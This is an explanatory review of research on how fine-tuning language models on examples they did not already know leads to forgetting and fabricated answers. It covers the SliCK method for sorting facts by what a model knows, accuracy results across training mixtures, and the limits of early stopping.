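# How unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine language model answers to unfamiliar queries

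## What are unfamiliar examples, and how is unfamiliarity measured?

An unfamiliar example is a question paired with an answer that a language model could not have produced before it was fine-tuned on that example. Fine-tuning data contains many of them, mostly by accident, because the people who write the answers cannot see which facts a given model has already learned. Researchers have suspected since at least 2021 that such examples make models less truthful, and experiments from 2024 gave some support to this. Models that learned unfamiliar answers made more mistakes on facts they had already learned, and their replies to unfamiliar questions came to resemble the answers in their unfamiliar examples.

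A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, has absorbed many facts but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with the answer, more questions, or a remark about how important the question is, because all of these follow questions in ordinary writing, as Goldberg explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

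Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts, write an answer to each, and train the base model further to reproduce those answers token by token. The answer in each example is called its target.

Much of the research on unfamiliar examples uses closed-book question answering, in which a model answers short factual questions from its parameters alone. PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model from 2023, correctly answers "Ernest Holmes" every time it is asked "Who founded Science of Mind?" When it is asked "Where is Benedict located?", its answers vary among Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, while the reference answer is Hubbard County. Both questions are short and have a correct two-word answer, so someone writing training data could tell which one is unfamiliar to the model only from the model's own behaviour.

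### Forgetting and fabrication

A fine-tuned model can get these two questions wrong in different ways. Forgetting means losing an answer that the base model had, as when the fine-tuned model names somebody other than Holmes. If the model instead places Benedict in a county it has no grounds for choosing, it has made up an answer that the base model never had, which is fabrication. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both, which makes their results easy to misread.

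Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, use "hallucination" to mean forgetting, where the fine-tuned model cannot answer a question that the base model could. They measure forgetting by accuracy on test questions. Because they removed every overlap of subjects and answers between training and test data, the fine-tuned model still cannot answer test questions that the base model could not. When one fine-tuned model scores below another, nearly all of the difference therefore comes from questions the base model could answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, use "hallucination" to mean fabrication, which is giving plausible but false responses to queries that go beyond what the model knows.

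The difference affects which remedy is appropriate, because "I don't know" is a good reply about Benedict but a bad one about Science of Mind.

### Where the worry came from

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, made the argument before anyone had measured much. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is a case of it. The human demonstrator often has information that the model lacks. To imitate the demonstrator as closely as possible, the model has to average over everything the missing information might be. Write *h* for the missing information and *x* for what the demonstrator writes. Then the best imitation is

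P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h),

and drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* from the model's prior and then writing as though that value were an observed fact. The model guesses, in other words, and then adopts the confidence of a person who did not have to guess. Gao noted that the mismatch also runs the other way, since a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to imitate the demonstrator's ignorance.

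John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar case in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he pictured the base model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. A training example with the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the target "Sci-Fi" teaches the function to read off a fact in the graph. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example that asks for it, with the correct target "Solo", teaches the network to answer even when there is no fact to read off. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's output, because the larger model's answers draw on facts that the smaller one never learned.

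Goldberg's 2023 note, by its own account largely a longer restatement of Schulman's argument, distinguishes two possible effects of training a model on an answer outside its knowledge. The model might memorise that one question-answer pair, which does no harm and little good, or it might generalise and learn to make things up. Nobody can keep such examples out of the training data, because there is no list of what the model knows.

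Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. The argument identifies a lesson that the training data permits, but only experiments can show whether a network learns it. Readers made the same point in the comments under the note. One pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which SFT models hallucinated less than the base models. Another argued that training which updates all of a network's parameters also updates its store of facts, so the example about Han Solo might simply add the title, much as pretraining would. These objections were reasonable in 2023, and answering them required sorting training examples by what the model knew before training began.

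### SliCK: sorting facts by repeated questioning

Gekhman and colleagues devised such a method, called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They applied it to EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata entries, which each link a subject to an object through a relation such as "place of birth" or "capital". Each relation has a question template, such as "Where was [E] born?". For each question and its reference answer, they tested PaLM 2-S using the following steps.

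1. Draw ten random sets of four solved examples, all with the same relation as the question, and place each set in front of it. This makes ten prompts. The solved examples are there because a base model has had no training in following instructions and needs to see that a short answer should come next.
2. For each prompt, generate one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step (temperature 0).
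3. For each prompt, sample 16 further answers at temperature 0.5, a setting that lets less probable tokens through some of the time.
4. Mark an answer correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

That comes to 10 × (1 + 16) = 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million for the dataset. The fraction of correct answers at temperature T estimates P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the chance that model M, prompted with question q, produces the right answer a. The four categories are based on two of these fractions, one for the greedy answers and one for the sampled ones.

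| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Sample question | Reference answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan; Punta Gorda |
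| WeaklyKnown | all wrong | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Film director; actor; musician; journalist |
| Unknown | all wrong | all wrong | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana; New Mexico; Washington; Texas |

Gekhman and colleagues treat HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together as Known. By their figures 24% of EntityQuestions is HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. (Their counts for the twelve relations used in training work out slightly differently, nearer 24, 25, 17 and 34%.)

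A question counts as Unknown only if all 170 of the model's answers are wrong, on the reasoning that a model that sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. This rule can credit the model with knowledge it lacks. Many people are journalists, for example, so 160 guesses at a stranger's occupation may well include the right one by luck. WeaklyKnown therefore probably mixes faint knowledge with lucky guesses. The counts per relation also suggest this. Under 5% of the "Which country is [E] located in?" questions are Unknown, compared with 54% of the "Where was [E] educated?" questions. The model may know more about countries, but its guesses are also more likely to be right because there are far fewer countries than schools.

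Vague questions have the opposite effect. More than one place is called Benedict, and a model that answered about a different one would be put in the same category as a model that had no information about any of them.

Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts, which no model can have learned, although they would have been simpler to use. Facts with an invented subject and an invented object cover only a small part of the cases that arise in practice, where the person or town is usually familiar and one detail about it is missing. Pairing a real subject with an invented object, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in London, contradicts something the model has probably learned, so training on it would overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one.

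### Does the label predict anything?

If a question really is Unknown, a model should still fail on it after fine-tuning on other questions. In the 2024 experiments, accuracy on Unknown test questions was at most 3.2% for every training mixture that Gekhman and colleagues compared by category. The finer categories also predicted accuracy. One model, fine-tuned on a natural mixture of all four categories and stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, correctly answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown.

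All ten prompts are necessary because the choice of solved examples changes what the model produces. With fewer prompts, more questions that the model could answer were labeled Unknown. Exact matching also rejects some correct answers. When the researchers checked 100 answers that had failed the match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were correct at a different level of detail. A question can therefore be labeled Unknown because the model consistently phrases the right answer differently, though at this error rate the effect on a whole category should be modest.

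Testing for knowledge takes much less computation if the model is shown an answer and asked whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, P(True), in 2022 to have models assess their own answers. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the option "True". Gekhman and colleagues instead used the reference answer as the proposed answer, and labelled a question as unknown if the score fell below a threshold. They then compared P(True) with SliCK at thresholds that put the same share of test questions in the unknown group. After fine-tuning, the model could answer far more of the questions that P(True) had labelled unknown, so SliCK was better at separating unknown questions from known ones. They describe the comparison as preliminary, and it covers one model.

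### Unfamiliarity as a score

Kang and colleagues define an unfamiliar query as one that matches the fine-tuning data in style and differs only in requiring knowledge the base model lacks. (A query in a strange format causes a different problem, often nonsensical answers.) They score a query's unfamiliarity by how badly the base model, here Llama 2 7B, does on it when the prompt contains a few solved examples. They use a scale so they can track how a model's answers change as queries move further from its knowledge.

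How they compute the score depends on the task. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects with options A to D, the score is the negative log likelihood of the correct letter, −log p, where p is the probability that the base model gives it. The score is 0 when the model is certain of the correct letter and rises as p falls. Kang and colleagues counted an example as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to p below about 0.70, so a question counts as unfamiliar even if the model gives the correct letter a probability of 60%, above the 25% expected from guessing. Many MMLU questions also require calculation or reasoning, and a high score on those may reflect missing skill as much as missing facts.

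TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short free-form answers. Here the researchers sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. More than 6 wrong made the question unfamiliar. (For longer texts such as biographies they counted false statements.)

These cut-offs are much looser than SliCK's. A trivia question that the base model gets right in 5 of 12 attempts counts as unfamiliar for Kang and colleagues, but SliCK would class it as Known, because a single correct answer is enough. Their unfamiliar examples therefore include many that the base model partly knows. If anything, this should make the effects of unfamiliar examples harder to detect. It also means that the numbers from the two studies cover different populations of questions. Kang and colleagues say that their account fits wholly unfamiliar queries best, and that many real queries fall between familiar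 and unfamiliar.

Later papers set the thresholds differently. *When to Trust Context* (2025) keeps SliCK's four category names but uses a single four-example prompt and 32 samples, with cutoffs at 85%, 30% and anything above zero. *HACK* (2025), which sorts hallucinations partly by whether the model knew the answer, stays closer to the original method and uses both greedy and sampled answers. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tests recall of identifiers for terms in biomedical vocabularies, and counts one correct answer in 50 samples at temperature 1.0 as latent knowledge. More samples or a higher temperature will turn some unknown facts into weakly known ones, so whether a fact counts as unfamiliar depends partly on how the model is sampled.

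### A model may store a fact and fail to produce it

A more serious weakness is that SliCK and the unfamiliarity scores both measure only what a model produces, so they can miss information that the model holds but does not produce. The 3.2% result does not resolve this, because it is also based on the model's outputs.

The most direct evidence comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). They took about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured how well different scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question, a model's knowledge K under a score S is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which S ranks the correct answer higher. Some scores, including P(True), use only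 the model's output probabilities. They compared these with the score from a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how this works. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The output probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three of them, so K = 3/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight and puts "Volvo Buses" first, an answer that never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

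Averaged over models and relations, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 7.2% of all questions, no sample was correct and the reference answer had a negligible probability, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate. So roughly one in eight of the questions that a model never answered correctly concerned a fact it had evidently stored. This estimate is rough and comes from instruction-tuned models, but it uses the same dataset that SliCK sorted.

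P(True) did better here than the other output-based scores in every setting, despite doing poorly against SliCK. This is probably because the two comparisons test different things. SliCK is good at finding questions that a model will fail to answer, while P(True) measures whether a model recognises the answer when shown it, and a model can recognise answers that it cannot produce.

The size of the gap seems to depend on the size of the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the answer, or that passage with its last sentence replaced by a question. They count it as known if the model can answer four separate questions about it, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. In each case the model has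 to be right more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. For models like these, most wrong answers are failures of recall. The smaller Gemma3 models encoded fewer facts, failing on 85% with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion.

The recall failures are also more common for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Rare facts presumably make up the Unknown category too.

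Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but could not directly recall. It recovered at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded, which is evidence that the two groups differ. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models correctly answer simple factual questions whose answers are otherwise practically unreachable. SliCK uses immediate short answers, so it can classify a fact as Unknown even if the model could recall it by reasoning first.

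Some of this overstates the problem for SliCK. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model can answer questions about it in both directions, while SliCK tests only one. Their encoding test also gives the model about a hundred words of the original article, which helps it a lot. And Llama 2 7B, the model that Kang and colleagues used, is nearer in size to the small Gemma models than to GPT-5, so it had probably never stored much of what it could not answer. It would be unsafe to assume the same of today's largest models. Training them on an example that SliCK labels Unknown might teach them to recall a fact they already store, and there is no reason to expect that to have the same side effects as adding a new fact.

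Forgetting has the same ambiguity. When a fine-tuned model fails to correctly answer a question that its base model could answer, its parameters may no longer store the fact, or they may still store it while the model outputs something else. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and counted them together, so their count of lost answers is an upper limit on the number of lost facts.

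## When are unfamiliar examples learned, and what does learning them cost?

Gekhman and colleagues used each question's SliCK label to build training sets with the same size and mix of topics that differed only in how many examples were Unknown. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each set for far longer than developers usually do. After every pass through the data, they checked how many training answers the model reproduced and how many test questions it answered correctly. The model learned the Unknown examples last, and as it learned them, it began to give wrong answers about facts it had previously gotten right.

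Every training set contained 6,142 questions from 12 relations, such as place of birth, spouse and record label. The number of questions from each relation was the size of that relation's scarcest category. For example, only 206 of the record-label questions were HighlyKnown, so every set contained 206 questions about record labels. The researchers could therefore fill a whole set from a single category without changing the mix of topics.

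Training updated all of the model's parameters over 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. By the end, the model gave the target answer to every training question, a state the researchers call convergence. In each run, accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and a developer who uses early stopping would keep the model from that point. The final test consisted of 10,481 questions on the same 12 relations.

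Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, however long the training lasted. The effect was much stronger at convergence than at early stopping, and the drop reached 14 points at worst. The conclusions were the same with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

### The order of learning

In the run with equal numbers of Known and Unknown examples, when development accuracy peaked, the model had fitted (gave the target answer to) most of the Known training examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It fitted the remaining Unknown examples over the following epochs, while development accuracy declined. The other mixtures showed the same imbalance at early stopping.

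The model probably learns Known examples faster because they have so much in common. It can already produce their answers, so it mainly has to learn to follow the question with a short answer, which is the same across thousands of examples. Each Unknown example requires a new association of its own. Learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County, for instance, doesn't help the model place any other town. Gekhman and colleagues measured the speeds but did not test this explanation.

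In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models and measured forgetting more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it only on other HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly under all 20 of their prompts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown answers, and stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same pattern and ended at 85 to 86%.

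### Harmful, or only useless?

All the sets were the same size, so a set with more Unknown examples had fewer Known ones. Accuracy could therefore have fallen because there were fewer useful examples, even if the Unknown ones had no effect. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on what remained.

Deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference at early stopping, which makes sense if the model had not yet learned most of them. At convergence, models trained on the full sets did much worse than models trained on the filtered ones, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown examples. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so 50 epochs of training did little damage when the model already knew all the facts.

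One weakness of this comparison is that a filtered set is smaller, so 50 epochs on it involve fewer parameter updates, which might reduce the damage whatever the examples contain. But the series also included a set with the full 6,142 questions and no Unknown examples, and accuracy hardly fell with that set either. In a similar control, Kaplan and colleagues trained their three models only on HighlyKnown questions, and accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 95 to 97%.

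### What one unfamiliar fact costs

To put a number on the damage, Gekhman and colleagues took the test accuracy of every model after every epoch and fitted a linear formula to it:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples)

Accuracy is in percent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across these snapshots (R² = 0.86). With 6,142 training examples and 10,481 test questions, the coefficients imply that the model loses roughly one correct test answer for every seven Unknown examples it learns and gains roughly one for every eight Known examples it learns.

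Take the half-and-half set, and suppose that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. Those are 45% and 5% of the whole set, so the formula gives

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 ≈ 39.8.

Once the model has fitted everything, both shares are 50%:

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.50 − 8.3 × 0.50 = 36.4.

The formula predicts that accuracy falls by 3.4 points. In the runs used as the comparison for a test of "I don't know" targets, it fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 to 38.8. The formula is therefore fairly close on the size of the fall, but its predicted accuracy is two or three points too low at both stages.

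For a set of only Unknown examples, the linear fit instead overestimates accuracy at convergence, predicting 28.6 when the model scored 25.8. The true relationship therefore seems to be curved. Between early stopping and convergence, accuracy fell by 4.2 points when half of the examples were Unknown and by 11.7 points when all of them were, so doubling the share nearly tripled the drop.

The high R² is also weaker evidence of causation than it looks. The number of Unknown examples fitted rises from epoch to epoch, but so do other quantities, such as the number of updates and the distance from the base model, and any of these would correlate with falling accuracy. Consecutive snapshots of one run also closely resemble each other, so the formula is based on fewer independent observations than data points. The filtering test is better evidence because the researchers changed the data themselves.

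Kaplan and colleagues supplied further evidence by keeping the data the same and restricting what the model could learn from it. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same mixture several times, each time allowing only some of its parameters to change:

| Parameters allowed to change | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers, which move information between words | 1.0% | 93.1% |
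| One part of the feed-forward layers ("down") | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Another part of the feed-forward layers ("gate" and "up") | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |

All five models trained on the same unfamiliar facts, and the ones that learned more of them forgot more. This is evidence against the idea that exposure to unfamiliar examples is enough to cause forgetting. The pattern is not perfectly regular, because two runs that changed even smaller parts of the attention layers learned under 1% of the Unknown facts and still ended at 90.1%. Freezing parameters also limits how much the model can change overall, so this experiment does not completely separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of changing the model a lot.

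LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced the damage only slightly. With LoRA, the same model learned about 95% of the Unknown facts and ended at 83.4% at best. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts, and sorted about 21,000 facts by how well the model knew them before and after training. In almost all of their training set-ups, more facts moved to a lower category than to a higher one. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer falsely, also fell as it learned more new facts.

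### How far the damage spreads

The 12 relations in the training data also supplied the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside seven others, which included who founded a company, who wrote a book and who performed a song. Accuracy on these fell too, by up to 6 points. The formula for them is

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 3.0 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples)

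with an R² of 0.95. So learning where some obscure towns are can cost a model the name of a founder it used to know, although the cost is less than half of what it is for the relations in the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues see this result as support for the idea that the model learns a general habit of giving answers without any basis. Some kinds of interference between stored facts could also explain it.

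The damage seems to be greatest for questions that resemble the training data, and almost disappears for questions on different topics in a very different format. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either Known or Unknown questions from EntityQuestions and then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The two versions scored 67.1% and 66.1% at early stopping, and the gap was smaller at convergence. On new EntityQuestions items outside the original test set, the same two models were 9 points apart at early stopping.

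### The best-known facts are not the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on the facts a model knows best, which would avoid any harm from Unknown examples, did not give the best result. They trained on 6,142 examples from each of four categories in turn, and on a natural mixture of all four. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and then at convergence.

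| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
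| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy, about 3 points above training on HighlyKnown ones. Most of the advantage came from the MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was nearly 10 points higher, while accuracy on the HighlyKnown questions was almost the same. Training on the MaybeKnown set until convergence lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The natural mixture did just as well with early stopping. Apparently it is enough for a training set to contain some MaybeKnown examples, as long as training ends before the model has learned the Unknown ones.

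Nobody has established why these examples help. One plausible reason is that they give the model practice in choosing between competing answers, which HighlyKnown questions do not. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, the base model sometimes answers Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda. Training on many such questions may strengthen whatever process selects the correct answer.

Two other studies support this. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown questions reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to under 5%, while training on their mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown questions left it at about 14%, so the unfamiliar examples helped in this respect. But the same mixture reduced accuracy on MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than on HighlyKnown facts, so facts that a model only partly knows are easier to lose.

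Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, worked with five Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. They sorted questions about places into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, and fine-tuned on 1,920 questions from one group at a time. For both Llama 3 models, the middle group, with more than a quarter and up to half of the completions correct, was the best to train on:

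| Training questions | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Never completed correctly | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| Correct in up to a quarter of attempts | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Correct in a quarter to a half | 57.5% | 54.9% |
| Correct in a half to three quarters | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Correct in more than three quarters | 53.9% | 51.8% |

(The percentages are averages over five groups of test questions, sorted in the same way.)

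The Unknown-only run of Gekhman and colleagues shows forgetting most clearly. The model answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at early stopping but only 55.8% at convergence, almost a thousand fewer correct answers. The overall score understates this forgetting because gains elsewhere offset part of it. Weighted by category size, the model lost 13.6 points of accuracy on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions and gained 1.9 on the other two categories. None of the test facts appeared in the training data, so the small gain may only reflect less predictable guesses.

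### When a whole kind of fact is unfamiliar

In the mixtures above, the researchers spread the Unknown examples evenly over the relations, so every kind of question had some familiar examples unless the whole set was Unknown. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Dang, Hu and colleagues studied the effect of concentrating the unfamiliar facts in one kind of question.

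The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The names combine English first names with Chinese surnames, as in Darreus Hsiao, who studied dentistry at Zhejiang University. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could not have known these facts. The researchers then taught it the biographies of 2,000 people by continuing its pretraining on many rephrased versions of each. Half of those 2,000 supplied the known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model. The researchers therefore controlled which facts the model had met, whereas SliCK infers this from sampled answers. The known and unknown facts are artificial in the same way.

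They first trained a comparison model on known facts of all four types. Then they replaced one type completely with facts about the unknown people and left the other three as they were. After three epochs, accuracy on test questions of the replaced type had roughly halved:

| Replaced type | Accuracy when all training facts were known | Accuracy when the type was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
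| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

These are cases of forgetting, because the model had learned about the people in the test before fine-tuning began. The other three types, which still had known examples of their own, lost about 3% of their accuracy on average. Real-world questions from EntityQuestions, which were less similar to anything in the training set, lost about 18%.

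In a second experiment, the researchers replaced 5, 10, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the known facts of one type with unknown ones. In one version they kept the remaining known facts of that type, and accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts were in the majority. In the other they removed the remaining known facts, so that every example of the type was unfamiliar, and accuracy was already much lower at the smallest percentages. Judging by the size of the dataset, 5% is about 50 unfamiliar questions among 3,000 familiar ones of other types, or less than 2% of the training data. A wholly unfamiliar type thus does more harm than its share of the data would suggest, and a developer who looks only at the overall percentage of unfamiliar examples can miss this effect.

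Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to the familiar examples, which keep the model's attention on the name in the question. But removing them also leaves far fewer training questions of that type. Training on equally few questions, all familiar, would have separated the two effects.

The result also held when the researchers repeated the first experiment with real facts instead of invented people. They used four relations from EntityQuestions (capital, occupation, headquarters and language), with 500 training questions for each. Replacing one relation with Unknown facts cut accuracy on that relation by 37% on average. Accuracy fell by 3% on the other three relations and by 7% on a broader set of real questions.

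They also varied the model and the length of training. The figures below give the average percentage change in accuracy relative to the comparison model, so −50 means half the comparison model's accuracy.

| Model | Epochs | Replaced type | Other three types | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | −52% | −3% | −7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | −54% | −3% | −18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | −53% | −2% | −14% |
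| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | −49% | −8% | −8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | −50% | −1% | −11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | −81% | −2% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | −74% | −3% | −10% |

The figures for real-world questions vary a lot from one replaced type to another, so differences within the last column mean little. The two larger models lost more on the replaced type than the small ones did. They also trained with a lower learning rate, so the comparison is rough, but these results show no sign that larger models lose less.

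**Reasoning tasks.** Fine-tuning data often requires a model to use a fact as well as state it, so Dang and colleagues wrote 12 tasks that do this. In one, the model must give the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death. In another, it must give the odd-numbered letters in the name of the person's major. The training answers state the fact before working out the result. The researchers trained on all 12 tasks together with the plain questions, making the facts unknown in one task at a time.

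Accuracy on the affected task usually fell sharply, from 67.7% to 9.1% on death anniversaries and from 70.7% to 14.1% on the letters of the major. It fell less where a guess has a good chance of being right, such as on whether a birth year is odd (77.7% to 64.3%). None of the other reasoning tasks lost as much as 5 points.

Accuracy on the plain questions fell by about 2 points on average, even though their training examples were still familiar, while accuracy on the other reasoning tasks hardly changed. The average is a poor predictor of what any particular training set will do, because the effect varied widely in both directions. Accuracy on majors was 29.7% in the comparison model and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% depending on which reasoning task had the unknown facts.

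The damage also occurred in continued pretraining. When the researchers presented the same question-and-answer pairs as further pretraining text, replacing known birth years with unknown ones lowered accuracy on birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. That run used a batch size of 16 and so involved few updates. With a batch size of 1, the model made many more updates on the same data, and accuracy was 41.9% with known birth years and 1.9% with unknown ones.

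### What early stopping can and cannot prevent

Early stopping works well for mixed training sets. In the first results of Gekhman and colleagues, the model learned the harmful examples last, so a developer could end training before it got to them. But the model trained only on Unknown examples was already 6 points behind the one trained on the natural mixture at early stopping, and in several later experiments, large losses appeared after very little training.

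Dang and colleagues' small model could reproduce only about half of the unknown training answers after three epochs and more than 95% after twenty. Yet its accuracy on the replaced type had halved after a single epoch and did not get much worse after that. The drop in accuracy therefore cannot have depended on learning all the unfamiliar answers.

Ye and colleagues also trained for just one epoch. Llama 3 8B answered 93.2% of the best-known test facts correctly after training on the best-known questions, but 83.5% after training on questions that the base model never got right. For the 70B model, accuracy was 89.8% and 72.1%. Accuracy peaked at 240 training questions for every group, familiar or not, and then declined, most steeply with the unfamiliar questions. Some forgetting therefore comes from further training itself.

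Gong and colleagues, who followed the 2024 protocol, make it possible to compare the two effects directly. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on EntityQuestions:

| Training examples | Early stopping | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Unknown | 28.3% | 24.8% |

For the model trained on Unknown examples, early stopping was worth 3.5 points, while training on Known examples instead was worth 12.

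Together, these studies suggest that unfamiliar examples do harm in two ways. When a model gradually memorises them alongside familiar ones, it forgets other facts late in training, and early stopping prevents most of that. When the training data contains no familiar examples of some kind of question, the model does badly on that kind almost from the start of training, probably because it is never trained to recall such facts. Early stopping does not help with this, but adding familiar examples should.

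Much of the early loss may be a failure to recall facts the model still has. When Gong and colleagues put a few solved examples with short explanations before each question, the accuracy of the early-stopped model trained on Unknown facts rose from 28.3% to 41.6%, and that of the one trained on Known facts rose from 40.3% to 43.5%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2. They reported the best of three sets of prompts for the model trained on Unknown facts, which somewhat inflates its score, but a model that had lost the facts could not have recovered so many answers from a better prompt.

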